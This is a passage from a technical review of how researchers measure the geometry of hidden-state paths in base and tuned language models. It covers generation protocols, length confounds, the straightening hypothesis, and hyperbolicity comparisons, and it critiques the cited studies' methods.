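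Using fixed text also has a drawback. A tuned model seldom reads the base model's text in use, and G. and Lindsey give a similar warning about tests that present a model with text it didn't write as if it had. The 106° in the example shows the effect of the new weights on a given text, but not the path the tuned model takes when it writes its own. Text from a person or a third model treats the two models more evenly, but it cannot reveal how a model is affected by reading its own output.

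### Recording a generated path

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, sets out a two-pass protocol for getting a path from a reply. In the first pass, the model receives a prompt of $P$ tokens and writes $T$ tokens. In the second pass, the model reads all $P+T$ tokens in one go, without writing anything, and the researcher saves the hidden states. If $H_k$ is the state of token $k$, counting from zero, the path is

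$$h_0 = H_{P-1}, \qquad h_t = H_{P-1+t} \quad (t = 1, \dots, T).$$

The path starts at the last prompt token because the model predicts the first token of its reply from that state.

Under causal attention, the second pass reproduces the hidden states that the model computed while writing, apart from rounding. It also adds the state for the last token of the reply, which has none unless the model goes on to read it. States collected during writing are easy to misalign by one position, because at each step the newest state belongs to the token the model has just read, one place before the token it is choosing.

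The researcher can use the same second pass for the crossed design by running the other model over the saved tokens. This works well for a base model and its tuned version because they normally split text into tokens the same way. Qwen3 and OLMo3 split text differently from each other, so the steps of their paths don't correspond one to one.

Sampling settings matter in the first pass. Anderson always takes the most probable next token, while Gjølbye and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens less strongly. G. and Lindsey found that the entropy of the base Llama 3.1 70B stayed roughly level over a text when it sampled at a temperature of 1, but fell steadily at lower temperatures as predictable words built up in its input. A low temperature can therefore change the base model's text, and so its path, even without any tuning.

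Anderson used the protocol on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with problems in law, science, code and mathematics. Neither model derives from the other, and Anderson included no base model, so the results concern size and subject matter, not tuning. In every subject and at both sizes, the average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4, a turning angle of about 114°. Anderson calls this oscillation and attributes it to attention and feedforward layers working against each other. A simpler reading is that successive states resemble each other only weakly. Unrelated states would give −0.5, and by Xu and colleagues' formula −0.4 corresponds to a state that keeps only a fifth of the one before it. The states came from the final layer, where each mostly serves to predict a different next token, so a weak resemblance is not surprising.

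### Templates, boundaries and layers

The last prompt token is part of the marker that opens the model's turn if the prompt uses a chat template, and the last word or punctuation mark of the question if it doesn't. If a researcher gives the tuned model its template and the base model the bare question, the two generated paths start from different kinds of token, which affects displacement and directness.

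Leaving the template off for both models is not neutral, because the tuned model was trained with one. G. and Lindsey presented each answer as the model's own turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. The Instruct model's entropy changed considerably with the format, and the base model's only modestly. They also found that the Instruct model had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text without a template. These two conditions differ in author, genre and template, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Running both models with and without the template takes more work, but a difference between the models that holds in both cases cannot be an artefact of the template.

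Some templates also insert a default system prompt, an instruction about who the model is or how it should behave, which can change the hidden states even when the reply is identical. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this with a response that a model wrote under a neutral system prompt. The model then processed it twice, after two contrasting descriptions of the speaker. The hidden states on the response differed, and this difference must come from the descriptions because the response tokens were the same. The paper also cautions that a difference in hidden states does not show that the model would act differently, which applies to teacher forcing generally.

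The researcher must also decide where the generated segment ends. Anderson told the models to put a word such as "Final:" or "Verdict:" before the answer, which separates the working from the answer in the same way for both models. But generation stopped at 512 tokens, so a model that needs more is cut off partway through its working, and its last state is not comparable with that of a model that has finished.

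Gjølbye and colleagues had a harder case, because they compared models that mark their thinking with models that don't. For most of the reasoning models, they used the marked thinking block. For the others, they used everything before the first block of code, boxed answer or statement that a formula was satisfiable. On programming problems, these rules kept more than 90% of a typical output from the three reasoning models for which they give figures, but only 38% from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The comparison is therefore between a long deliberation and a short introduction to some code. Moving the boundary changed the main results by an average of 0.009 on a correlation scale for the reasoning models and 0.090 for the other models.

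The choice of layer can decide the result, even though it is simpler for a base model and its tuned version, where layer 20 of one corresponds to layer 20 of the other. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded five evenly spaced layers and reported the median. For reasoning models on logic problems, their main correlation ranged from −0.30 to +0.49 depending on the model and layer, so a researcher who recorded only one layer could have reported either sign. The best layer may also differ between prompt and reply. Wang and colleagues found that prompt states matched the images best at intermediate layers and generated states matched them best at late layers. Although they did not measure path shape, their finding is a good reason to choose several layers in advance and report them all.

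### How many observations does one reply contain?

A reply of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 hidden states and nearly as many turning angles, but nothing like 1,000 independent observations. Two neighbouring turning angles share a step. The states themselves also overlap heavily in content. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, ran two pretrained models over ordinary text and tried to reconstruct each state as a weighted sum of the states before it. With 500 earlier tokens, they could account for up to 80% of the state's variance. (In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 12%.)

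If neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.8 that faded steadily with distance, an average over 900 tokens would be no more precise than one over 100 independent tokens. A standard error that treats the 900 as independent would be three times too small. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations change with position in the text, so no single correction factor applies. The number of dimensions that the states occupy also grows with position. Two models' replies should therefore be compared over the same range of positions, which excludes any positions that only the longer reply has.

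The usual remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. The researcher computes one number per model and prompt, subtracts one model's number from the other's, and checks whether the differences are consistent across prompts. When most of the variance lies between prompts, computing time is better used on more prompts than on more replies to each one. For one model, Gjølbye and colleagues collected 30 replies per programming problem and found that about 80% of the variance in directness lay between problems. At that level, five replies to one problem give about as much information about the average over all problems as 1.2 replies to different problems.

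### Why longer paths look less direct

A random walk's displacement grows only as the square root of the number of steps, because the dot products of different steps average zero. With $n$ independent steps of length $\ell$, the displacement is about $\sqrt{n}\,\ell$, while the path length is $n\ell$, so

$$D \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\ell}{n\,\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The walk's directness falls from about 0.10 at 100 steps to about 0.05 at 400 steps only because the walk is longer.

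Biologists have long faced this problem when tracking animals. Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008) show in *Random walk models in biology* that the mean squared displacement of an unbiased walk grows in proportion to time. If the walker also drifts steadily in one direction, mean squared displacement eventually grows with the square of time, so displacement grows in proportion to path length and directness levels off. If the states are instead unrelated to one another, displacement is no longer than a single typical step, and directness falls as $1/n$ over $n$ steps.

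| Kind of path | Directness at 100 steps | At 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steady advance plus independent variation of the same size | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated states | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

The contribution of length to a difference in directness therefore depends on what kind of path the model follows, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Anderson found a cosine of −0.4. By that measure, final-layer paths resemble the unrelated states more than the random walk, at least from one step to the next.

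Reply length affects other measures less, or in other ways. The average turning angle does not inherently depend on length, though long replies may differ in content from short ones. Effective rank does depend on length, because it cannot exceed the number of states.

### The test on reasoning models

Gjølbye and colleagues asked whether a model's path changes shape when the problem gets harder. Models give longer replies to harder problems, and the extra length alone would make their paths look less direct. The study used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, assuming that model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the problem's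 difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The estimates agreed moderately with existing ratings (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56).

For each model and layer they averaged directness over five replies per problem and fitted

$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $N_i$ is the average number of tokens in the replies to problem $i$. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the paths are more direct than the model's paths usually are at that length. The result for each model is the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty. Since each model has its own regression, the method does not ask which model's paths are more direct overall.

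On programming problems, the correction reversed the sign of the correlation between difficulty and path directness. The median correlation for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction, meaning that harder problems had less direct paths, and +0.41 after it.

| Corrected correlation of directness with difficulty (median) | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
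| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe the reversal as general to all three subjects. This overstates the result for mathematics, where the corrected values are close to zero and negative for the comparison models. On satisfiability, the correlation is positive but has little to do with reasoning training. The two groups differ clearly only on programming, where the reasoning models' paths also bent more evenly on harder problems. The corrected correlation for curvature variability was −0.52, against about zero for the comparison models.

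Programming is also where the two groups differ most in ability. By the study's estimates, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are equally good at the mathematics problems, but the reasoning model's odds of success on programming are about ten times as high. The contrast in paths remained among correct replies alone, with a correlation of +0.40 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the other group. This counts against the possibility that the different paths simply reflect being able to solve hard problems. Among incorrect replies, the reasoning models' correlation dropped to +0.10.

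The form of the length correction also matters. Consider three random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps, with directness of 0.100, 0.050 and 0.025. A straight line fitted to directness against the logarithm of length leaves a residual of −0.008 for the middle walk and +0.004 for the other two. If most replies were medium or long, the residual would rise with length, and therefore with difficulty, even if difficulty and shape were unrelated. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives. Correcting with $1/\sqrt{N}$, the form that suits a random walk, ordered the results almost as the original correction did (a rank agreement of +0.96). Using the logarithm of both directness and length, which would remove any power law, gave an agreement of −0.003. Comparing problems within bands of similar length gave −0.62.

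They report that the gap between the groups remains after all four corrections, though its size varies. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement of −0.62. If this figure covers the programming results of all eleven models, two rankings that both put every reasoning model above every comparison model would have to agree at +0.5 or better. Curvature variability gave more consistent results, with agreements of +0.96, +0.95 and +0.50, but it still depended somewhat on length after the main correction. The sign reversal is good evidence that uncorrected directness is misleading, but the value of +0.41 is less trustworthy.

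### What could explain the result on code?

A clearer linear estimate of problem difficulty does not explain why the reasoning models' paths are more direct. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this explanation by training linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to read difficulty from the last prompt token. On programming problems, the probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. On states from the replies, they did worse on the reasoning models.

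They then intervened on the direction the probe had found, mostly in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Erasing the directions that encode difficulty cut the probe's score on programming problems from 0.215 to 0.012 (where 1 is perfect prediction), but the correlation between directness and difficulty only fell from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This test is weaker than it looks because the model's states have 3,584 dimensions, and removing a handful of them barely changes the distances used to compute directness unless the path runs mainly along those few.

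In a second intervention, they added various amounts of the difficulty direction to every state while the model was thinking. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 with no trend, much as it did with random directions (0.26 to 0.43). Adding the same vector to every state shifts a path without changing its shape, so this could work only indirectly, through later layers or through the text. The experiment found no causal handle on the geometry, but neither intervention acted on the shape of the path itself. (The steering results list average lengths of 38,000 to 41,000 tokens, above the limit of 32,768 that the paper gives for its replies, so some setting or count must differ.)

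Differences in the text may also explain the result. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning on programming problems. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt accounted statistically for most or all of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning showed a weaker or different pattern. Because every model read only its own replies, we cannot tell whether reasoning training changed how the models process a text or only what they write about hard problems. The crossed design would help separate these two effects.

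The study compares reasoning-trained models with instruction-tuned ones, not tuned models with their base models. Gjølbye and colleagues call the pairs matched but do not state which checkpoint each reasoning model started from. The developers' own documentation mostly settles it:

| Reasoning model | Compared with | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
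| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Probably Qwen2.5-32B |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Phi-4 | Phi-4 |

Only in the Phi pair was one model clearly trained from the other. The models in each of the other pairs had different post-training on the same or a related base model. In the four R1-Distill pairs, the comparison model had preference tuning and the distilled model did not, since DeepSeek trained the distilled models using only SFT on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The contrast on code therefore can't be treated as an effect of preference tuning.

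### When tuning itself changes the length

Preference tuning may change the length of a model's replies. If so, a regression that pools replies from a base model and its preference-tuned version and controls for length will remove whatever part of tuning's effect works through length, and it can distort the estimate of the rest.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) faced this problem when measuring how often automatic detectors found disclosures in a model's responses, rather than geometry. Training on response style had shortened the responses about tenfold. Adding log length to the regression changed the sign of the estimated difference between the models, but the researchers rejected that analysis as over-adjusted. Instead, they gave each model the same target lengths and compared responses by assigned length, regardless of actual length.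 Assigning different lengths could reproduce most of the gap in disclosures.

Target lengths would suit a comparison of paths too, but they do not make the replies equally long. At a target of 800 characters, the base model in the Korean study wrote a median of 1,062, and a version that had gone through a different training stage wrote 620. Directness depends mathematically on length, so the researcher would still have to cut both replies to the same number of tokens to compare it. That compares the end of one reply with the middle of another, so it makes sense to report results for the full replies as well.

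## Why do language models straighten their paths, and should tuning straighten them further?

The straightening hypothesis gives the best-developed reason to expect a difference between base and tuned models in a fair comparison, one that controls for text, template and length. According to this hypothesis, a model trained to predict the next token learns to straighten its token paths because straighter paths are easier to extrapolate. Tuned models are generally more certain about the next token than their base models, so perhaps their paths should be even straighter.

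### From video frames to sentences

The idea began in vision research. The images that reach the retina follow a complex, irregular path over time, and the brain may transform this path into a straighter one, which would let it predict by linear extrapolation (as described by Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, in *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*). If the last step took the internal state from $x_1$ to $x_2$, the forecast for the next state is $x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)$. The researchers who proposed this found no such straightening in AlexNet, an early neural network that classifies images, and suspected that it arises only in systems that learn to predict.

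Hosseini and Fedorenko looked for straightening in language models, which learn to predict. They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, a base model with 48 layers. The average turning angle fell by roughly 10° between the first layer and the middle ones. It rose again in the later layers for some sentences, plausibly because the model must turn its states back into particular words. An untrained copy of the network showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone does not straighten the paths.

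Models that predicted text better straightened their paths more. Across five models of 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the drop in angle grew with the logarithm of model size. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on between 1 million and 1 billion words. With 1 million words, it barely straightened its paths. The effect grew up to 100 million words, then levelled off. The plateau comes partly from subtracting the first layer's angle, because the absolute angle kept falling with more data.

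The experiment most relevant to tuning compared human text with the model's own. Hosseini and Fedorenko took 5,815 real sentences, gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each, and let it write seven more. After "He is a", the real sentence went on "young pup and will learn over", while the model wrote "very good player, he is a". From about layer 7 onward, the model's versions followed straighter paths than the real sentences, and the gap was widest around layer 20. Since the same weights processed both, the difference comes from the text. But the model always chose the most probable token, which produces repetitive and unusually predictable text, as the second "he is a" suggests. The experiment therefore can't show whether the paths were straighter because the model was reading its own writing or because the writing was very predictable.

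Sentences with more surprising words had more crooked paths in the middle layers, but the correlation was weak, staying below about 0.2 even at its peak. A word counted as more surprising the more rarely it follows the two words before it in a large collection of text.

### How straight is a straightened path?

A path can become straighter and still be far too crooked for linear extrapolation to work. Suppose that every step has length $u$ and that the path turns by $\theta$ at each token. A forecast that repeats the last step then has a squared error of

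$$\lVert v_{k+1} - v_k \rVert^2 = 2u^2(1 - \cos\theta).$$

A forecast that the state will not move has a squared error of $u^2$, so repeating the last step is the better forecast only if $\cos\theta$ exceeds ½, meaning the path turns by less than 60°.

In Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots of individual sentences in GPT-2 XL, the angles at layers 1 and 20 range from roughly 100° to 130°. A fall from 120° to 110° cuts the error of the extrapolated forecast from $3u^2$ to about $2.7u^2$, which is still nearly three times the error of predicting no movement. So if GPT-2 XL extrapolates, it doesn't simply continue the last step of the whole vector. It might extrapolate a slowly changing part of the state, while the part specific to each token keeps the overall angle high.

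Slow change alone could also produce the whole effect, since the average angle falls from 120° to 110° if each state keeps only about a third of the previous one. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that training to predict may favour straight paths directly, or it may favour states that carry slowly changing information about the context, which straightens the path as a side effect. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the length of the useful context varies. If straightening appeared only where predictions depend on long contexts, the second explanation would be better.

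The evidence from brains does not settle this. Xu, Tang and colleagues used scans of two people who heard a ten-minute story ten times. Activity changed more slowly in regions further along the language-processing hierarchy, and they inferred straighter paths from that slowness. Their inference assumes a disputed link between slow change and straightness. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* found the strongest effects with a three-word window and attributes path structure to the way people plan their words. On that view, straightness is largely a property of human text, and a model that processes another kind of text may follow a differently shaped path just because the text differs.

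### Does curvature track uncertainty?

The argument about tuned models depends mostly on a later study by King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They analyzed single tokens instead of whole sentences, and tested whether the average of the three most recent turning angles predicts next-token entropy. They used two base models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and mainly story passages whose last word depends on the whole passage.

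Entropy was higher when the path had recently turned more sharply. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, where the paths are straightest, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy there. The lengths of the states and steps predicted entropy less well than curvature did at those layers.

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so King and colleagues could see when the relation appeared. In the earliest checkpoints, the paths were crooked at every layer and barely predicted entropy. At around 0.7% of training, or some 2 billion tokens, the angles in the early and middle layers fell and the correlation rose sharply, then kept strengthening. This timing fits the hypothesis, although much else changes in a model at that stage.

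The relation can also fail locally. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* found that a language model's paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence, just before surprise peaks. Two texts with different sentence lengths could therefore differ in average curvature even if they were equally predictable.

### What happened when the researchers bent the path

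To test whether curvature influences entropy, King and colleagues nudged the hidden state of a single token and let the model carry on from there. They did this at layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of 32 in Pythia. Each nudge was 20% as long as the step to the next token. For every token they tried 300 nudges and correlated the resulting changes in curvature with the changes in entropy. They drew the nudges from five sets of directions:

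| Where the nudges could point | Did entropy rise and fall with curvature? |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the full space | No reliable relation |
| Within a random plane | No reliable relation |
| Within the plane where states in general vary most | No reliable relation |
| Within the plane that best captures the steps of the current text | Yes |
| Within the plane of the two latest steps | Yes, most strongly |

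The paper shows the size of these correlations only in a chart. Even exact values would measure how consistently entropy followed curvature, not how many bits entropy changed per degree of turning.

King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends on curvature along the model's own path and is robust to changes elsewhere. Their positive results support this claim better than their negative results do. For a small nudge $\delta$, curvature changes by roughly $\delta \cdot g_C$ and entropy by roughly $\delta \cdot g_H$, where $g_C$ and $g_H$ are the gradients of curvature and entropy. Over random nudges in the full space, the correlation between the two changes is the cosine of the angle between $g_C$ and $g_H$.

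The direction $g_C$ lies in the plane of the two latest steps because, to a first approximation, only movement in that plane changes the turning angle. Entropy can depend on all 1,600 dimensions of a GPT-2 XL state. If $g_H$ were spread evenly over them, only $\sqrt{2/1600}$, or 3.5%, of its length would lie in the plane, and the full-space correlation would be 3.5% of the correlation within the plane. The full-space correlation would therefore be close to zero even if curvature mattered exactly as hypothesized.

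The positive results mean that, within the plane, the direction that bends the path more also tends to raise entropy. But the experiment changed the token's state as well as the angle. A nudge that straightens the path adds some of the previous token's state and subtracts some of the state before that. The drop in entropy might come from this new mixture of content rather than from the change in angle.

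At late layers of Pythia, the effect reversed, and nudges that bent the path more lowered entropy. These nudges also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the same mechanism. A prediction about tuned models therefore has to cover at least the middle layers.

In their last experiment, they trained three groups of small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. One group was trained with a penalty on the average turning angle at layers 7 and 8 of 12, another with a reward for turning, and the third with neither. The penalised models had lower entropy than the ordinary ones on all three test sets, and the rewarded models had higher entropy on two of the three. The differences were small, and they come only from sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction under both treatments, so they may overstate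 the effect on ordinary text.

The loss on held-out text was about the same in all three groups. Straighter paths made the models more confident but no better at prediction, a weaker result than one would hope for from the straightening hypothesis. Penalties at other layers consistently made prediction worse.

### Context straightens some paths and not others

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether a model also straightens its paths as it learns from its context, with no change to the weights. They used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, and averaged their measurements over layers 15 to 25. In one task, they placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model a list of the words visited on a random walk over it. At first the model has no information about which words are neighbours. By the end of a walk of about 1,000 tokens, it rated true neighbours well above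 the other words.

The model's paths straightened as it learned. On new five-word walks, the turning angle was 0.75 standard deviations smaller late in the context than early on. The paths also used fewer dimensions, by 1.37 standard deviations, and stretched further along a single direction, by 0.93 standard deviations. Over five context lengths, average straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores that the model gave to true neighbours. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because five averages that all rise with context length will correlate highly almost regardless of the mechanism.

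A harder version hid the grid by assigning four words to each of its 16 positions and showing one of them at random whenever the walk reached that position. Straightening still appeared, with a difference of 1.16. The difference was smaller but still clear (0.6) for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the context, where the model had to infer the link from the hidden grid. Straightening therefore does not require the exact sequence to have appeared before.

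Question-and-answer prompts gave a different result. Hosseini and colleagues showed the model eight solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and measured each part of the prompt separately, using only cases where the model got the final answer right. The fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with each example. The questions became less straight by 2.18 after the first example, then stayed about the same. The answers showed no trend. On multiple-choice riddles, eight examples made the list of options straighter (1.8) and the answer less straight (1.0).

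Hosseini and colleagues infer that a model uses context in several ways, only some of which straighten the path. When the input continues in the same way throughout, like a story or a walk over a grid, straightness is a fair sign of successful prediction. In a question-and-answer format, straightness can reflect a familiar template and be unrelated, or even inversely related, to the accuracy of the answer.

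### The prediction for tuned models

Tuning should straighten paths in the middle layers, the argument goes, because it lowers next-token entropy, and lower entropy goes with lower curvature in those layers. There is good evidence that tuning lowers entropy, at least for text the models write themselves. But the relation between entropy and curvature is among the tokens of one base model, and it may not hold between two models.

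Entropy can fall without the path becoming straighter. A model turns its score $z_i$ for each possible next token into a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the entropy of these probabilities but doesn't change the hidden states on a fixed text. Tuning could lower entropy in a similar way by changing only the last few layers to enlarge the scores, which would leave the middle-layer paths unchanged.

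Tuning resembles a lower temperature in one respect when judged by the models' outputs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which differ by both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Tuning and lowering the temperature each reduced the entropy of the generated text and made the models worse at predicting human-written text.

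Because of this finding, the straightening hypothesis also leads to two conflicting predictions. If paths straighten as models become more confident, as the work on entropy suggests, tuned models should have straighter paths. If paths straighten as predictions become more accurate, as the comparison of larger and smaller GPT-2 models suggests, tuned models should have more curved paths on human text, which they predict less well. Experiments on base models offer little help in choosing between these predictions, because increasing model size and training data both improves accuracy and straightens paths.

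Even if the relation between entropy and curvature held after tuning, it would predict only a small change in curvature. With a correlation of 0.15, a fall in entropy of one standard deviation goes with a fall in curvature of 0.15 standard deviations. If curvature had a standard deviation of 10° (a made-up figure), that would be 1.5°. Tuning could also change the relation. Chat training teaches a model a fixed template and a question-and-answer format, and in that format Gemma's straightness was no longer related to whether its answers were correct.

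There is some evidence about fine-tuning, though not about preference tuning. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose that an error-free path would be locally straight and that ordinary training leaves noise around it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already been through supervised and preference tuning, to translate English descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). For three tokens $s < r < t$ picked at random, they measured

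$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STP}} = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s)$$

on the last layer's hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the prediction loss but left this quantity at about 1.4, which corresponds to an angle of 114°. Huang and colleagues liken that to Brownian motion, but a random walk would give 1.0, and 1.4 is closer to the 1.5 of unrelated states.

Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{STP}}$ to the training loss with a weight of 0.08 reduced it to 0.6, an angle of 66°. With this penalty, a model trained on a sixteenth of the data matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. Accuracy was highest at a lower weight of 0.02, so the straightest model was not the most accurate. These results suggest that further supervised training does not by itself straighten the last layer's paths, but that developers can straighten them deliberately and may benefit from doing so. The middle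 layers, where the hypothesis applies best, could behave differently.

No published study appears to have tested the prediction directly, by measuring turning angles in a base model and its preference-tuned version on the same text. Hosseini and Fedorenko say they did not examine fine-tuning. Hosseini and colleagues chose the base version of Gemma 2 to avoid the effects of RLHF, although the caption of one supplementary plot names the instruction-tuned version.

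A direct test would take little compute. It would run a base model, its SFT version and its preference-tuned version on the same human-written passages, and record the absolute angles at several middle layers and the entropy at every token. If entropy fell but the angles did not change, tuning would be acting mainly on the later layers, as a lower temperature does. If the angles also fell, one would still need to check whether the slope of the relation between angle and entropy had changed. If it had, the same angle would correspond to a different degree of certainty before and after tuning.

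## Does tuning show more in the prompt or in the generated text?

Base and tuned models differ in both the prompt and the generated text. On an identical prompt, the difference can only come from the weights. The difference is sometimes larger in the generated text, but there the models have usually written different texts, and most studies don't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text. The relevant studies don't measure turning angles; they mainly measure how tree-like the distances between hidden states are and how well the states separate different prompts or emotions.

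To find where tuning shows more, the difference between the base and tuned models on the prompt should be compared with their difference on the generated text. Comparing a tuned model's reply with its own prompt would reveal little about tuning, because the two segments differ even in base models. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave prompts a lower probability per token than responses. The response is easier to predict because it follows the prompt, while the prompt has no text before it.

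### Prompt states in the hyperbolicity atlas

Yang and colleagues made the largest set of measurements on prompts. They left replies out of their main analysis so that differences in length, correctness and decoding would not affect the results. They gave ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the same 2,748 prompts from four datasets: MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and computed the hyperbolicity score, which is lower when the distances between hidden states are more tree-like.

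The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from it with both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. These are the median scores at the final layer, with a code-specialised relative in the last column:

| Prompts | Base | Instruct | Instruct minus base | Coder-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.549 | 0.476 | −0.073 | 0.474 |
| HumanEval | 0.676 | 0.539 | −0.137 | 0.438 |
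| WinoGrande | 0.648 | 0.539 | −0.109 | 0.484 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.604 | 0.471 | −0.133 | 0.472 |

The Instruct model's states are more tree-like on all four datasets, and the interquartile ranges of the two models' scores do not overlap on any of them. The average drop in score is 0.11, whereas going from the 1.5B base model to the 7B one lowers the pooled score by only 0.029. Post-training clearly changed how this model's states are arranged before it answers a prompt, at least at the last layer. However, Yang and colleagues list chat templates among the things that affect the score but do not state whether the Instruct model's prompts used one.

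The score cannot reveal differences between models in the middle layers, which are the layers the straightening hypothesis is about, because it is stuck at its maximum there. The base model's medians in these layers are 0.995 or 0.996 on every dataset, and the other models show a similar plateau. Yang and colleagues suggest that middle layers encode many competing relations at once, which no single tree could represent.

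Like the middle-layer values, the final-layer values cannot come from the printed formula. With the straight-line distances the paper uses, four points can score at most 0.29, the score for the corners of a square, and every median in the table is above that. If the researchers applied the same calculation to all the models, the ordering may well be meaningful, but the size of a gap is hard to interpret.

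The atlas doesn't provide a second clean comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Its Llama models are the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, so neither derives from the other. Their scores (base first) are almost equal on MATH500 (0.422 and 0.418) and WinoGrande (0.444 and 0.445), while the instruct model scores lower on HumanEval (0.522 and 0.448) and TruthfulQA (0.468 and 0.405). The version difference could have produced those gaps or hidden larger ones. The atlas also includes a proper pair, Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version, but the paper's tables omit the Instruct model's medians.

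### From the prompt to the generated code

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues measured both the prompt and the generated text. They gave 50 HumanEval prompts to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct and had each model generate up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. They then ran each model on its own prompt and continuation in one pass and recorded the hidden states.

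| Final-layer median | Base | Coder-Instruct | Difference | Prompts where the coder model scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.665 | 0.422 | −0.242 | 50 of 50 |
| Generated code only | 0.676 | 0.423 | −0.254 | 45 of 50 |
| Both together | 0.656 | 0.418 | −0.238 | 48 of 50 |

The gap is practically the same in the prompt and the generated code. Rescaling every state to the same length did not remove the gap in the generated code (−0.308), so differences in length alone do not explain the coder model's lower scores.

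Much of this gap may not come from instruction or preference tuning, because the coder model, unlike the ordinary Instruct model, had further pretraining on a large amount of code before its instruction tuning. In the larger table, the Instruct model is 0.137 below the base model on all 164 HumanEval prompts, and the coder model is 0.238 below it. On MATH500 and TruthfulQA, where training on code should matter less, the two tuned models are nearly identical. If the two effects simply add up, perhaps a little over half of the gap on code comes from general post-training and the rest from specialisation in code.

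Agreement between segments is also easy to find in this test, because the prompt and reply are both code. A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a Python function with a description of what it should do, and the model completes it. A chat question and a long prose answer differ much more, and the gap between the models might change from one to the other. The coder model also wrote more, with a median of 208 tokens against 142.

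Each model read only its own code, so the −0.254 combines the effect of the weights with the effect of the text. The crossed design would separate them. The result is similar to the one on the prompt, where the weights account for the entire gap, which suggests that they account for most of it here too. But the effect of the weights could have shrunk while the different text added to the gap.

### A prompt that gives the model an identity

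In *From Direction to Magnitude*, Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026) ask whether a system prompt that specifies an identity leads to a recognisably different hidden-state path, and whether tuning changes the form of that difference. They compared the identity prompt with a generic assistant prompt of the same length and with a plain 26-token baseline.

For each path, they linked every state to its nearest neighbours and computed the Ollivier-Ricci curvature of each link. They measured the gap between two conditions as the Wasserstein distance between their curvature values, which is roughly the average amount the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. To get a p-value, they shuffled the path labels and checked how often the resulting gap was as large as the real one.

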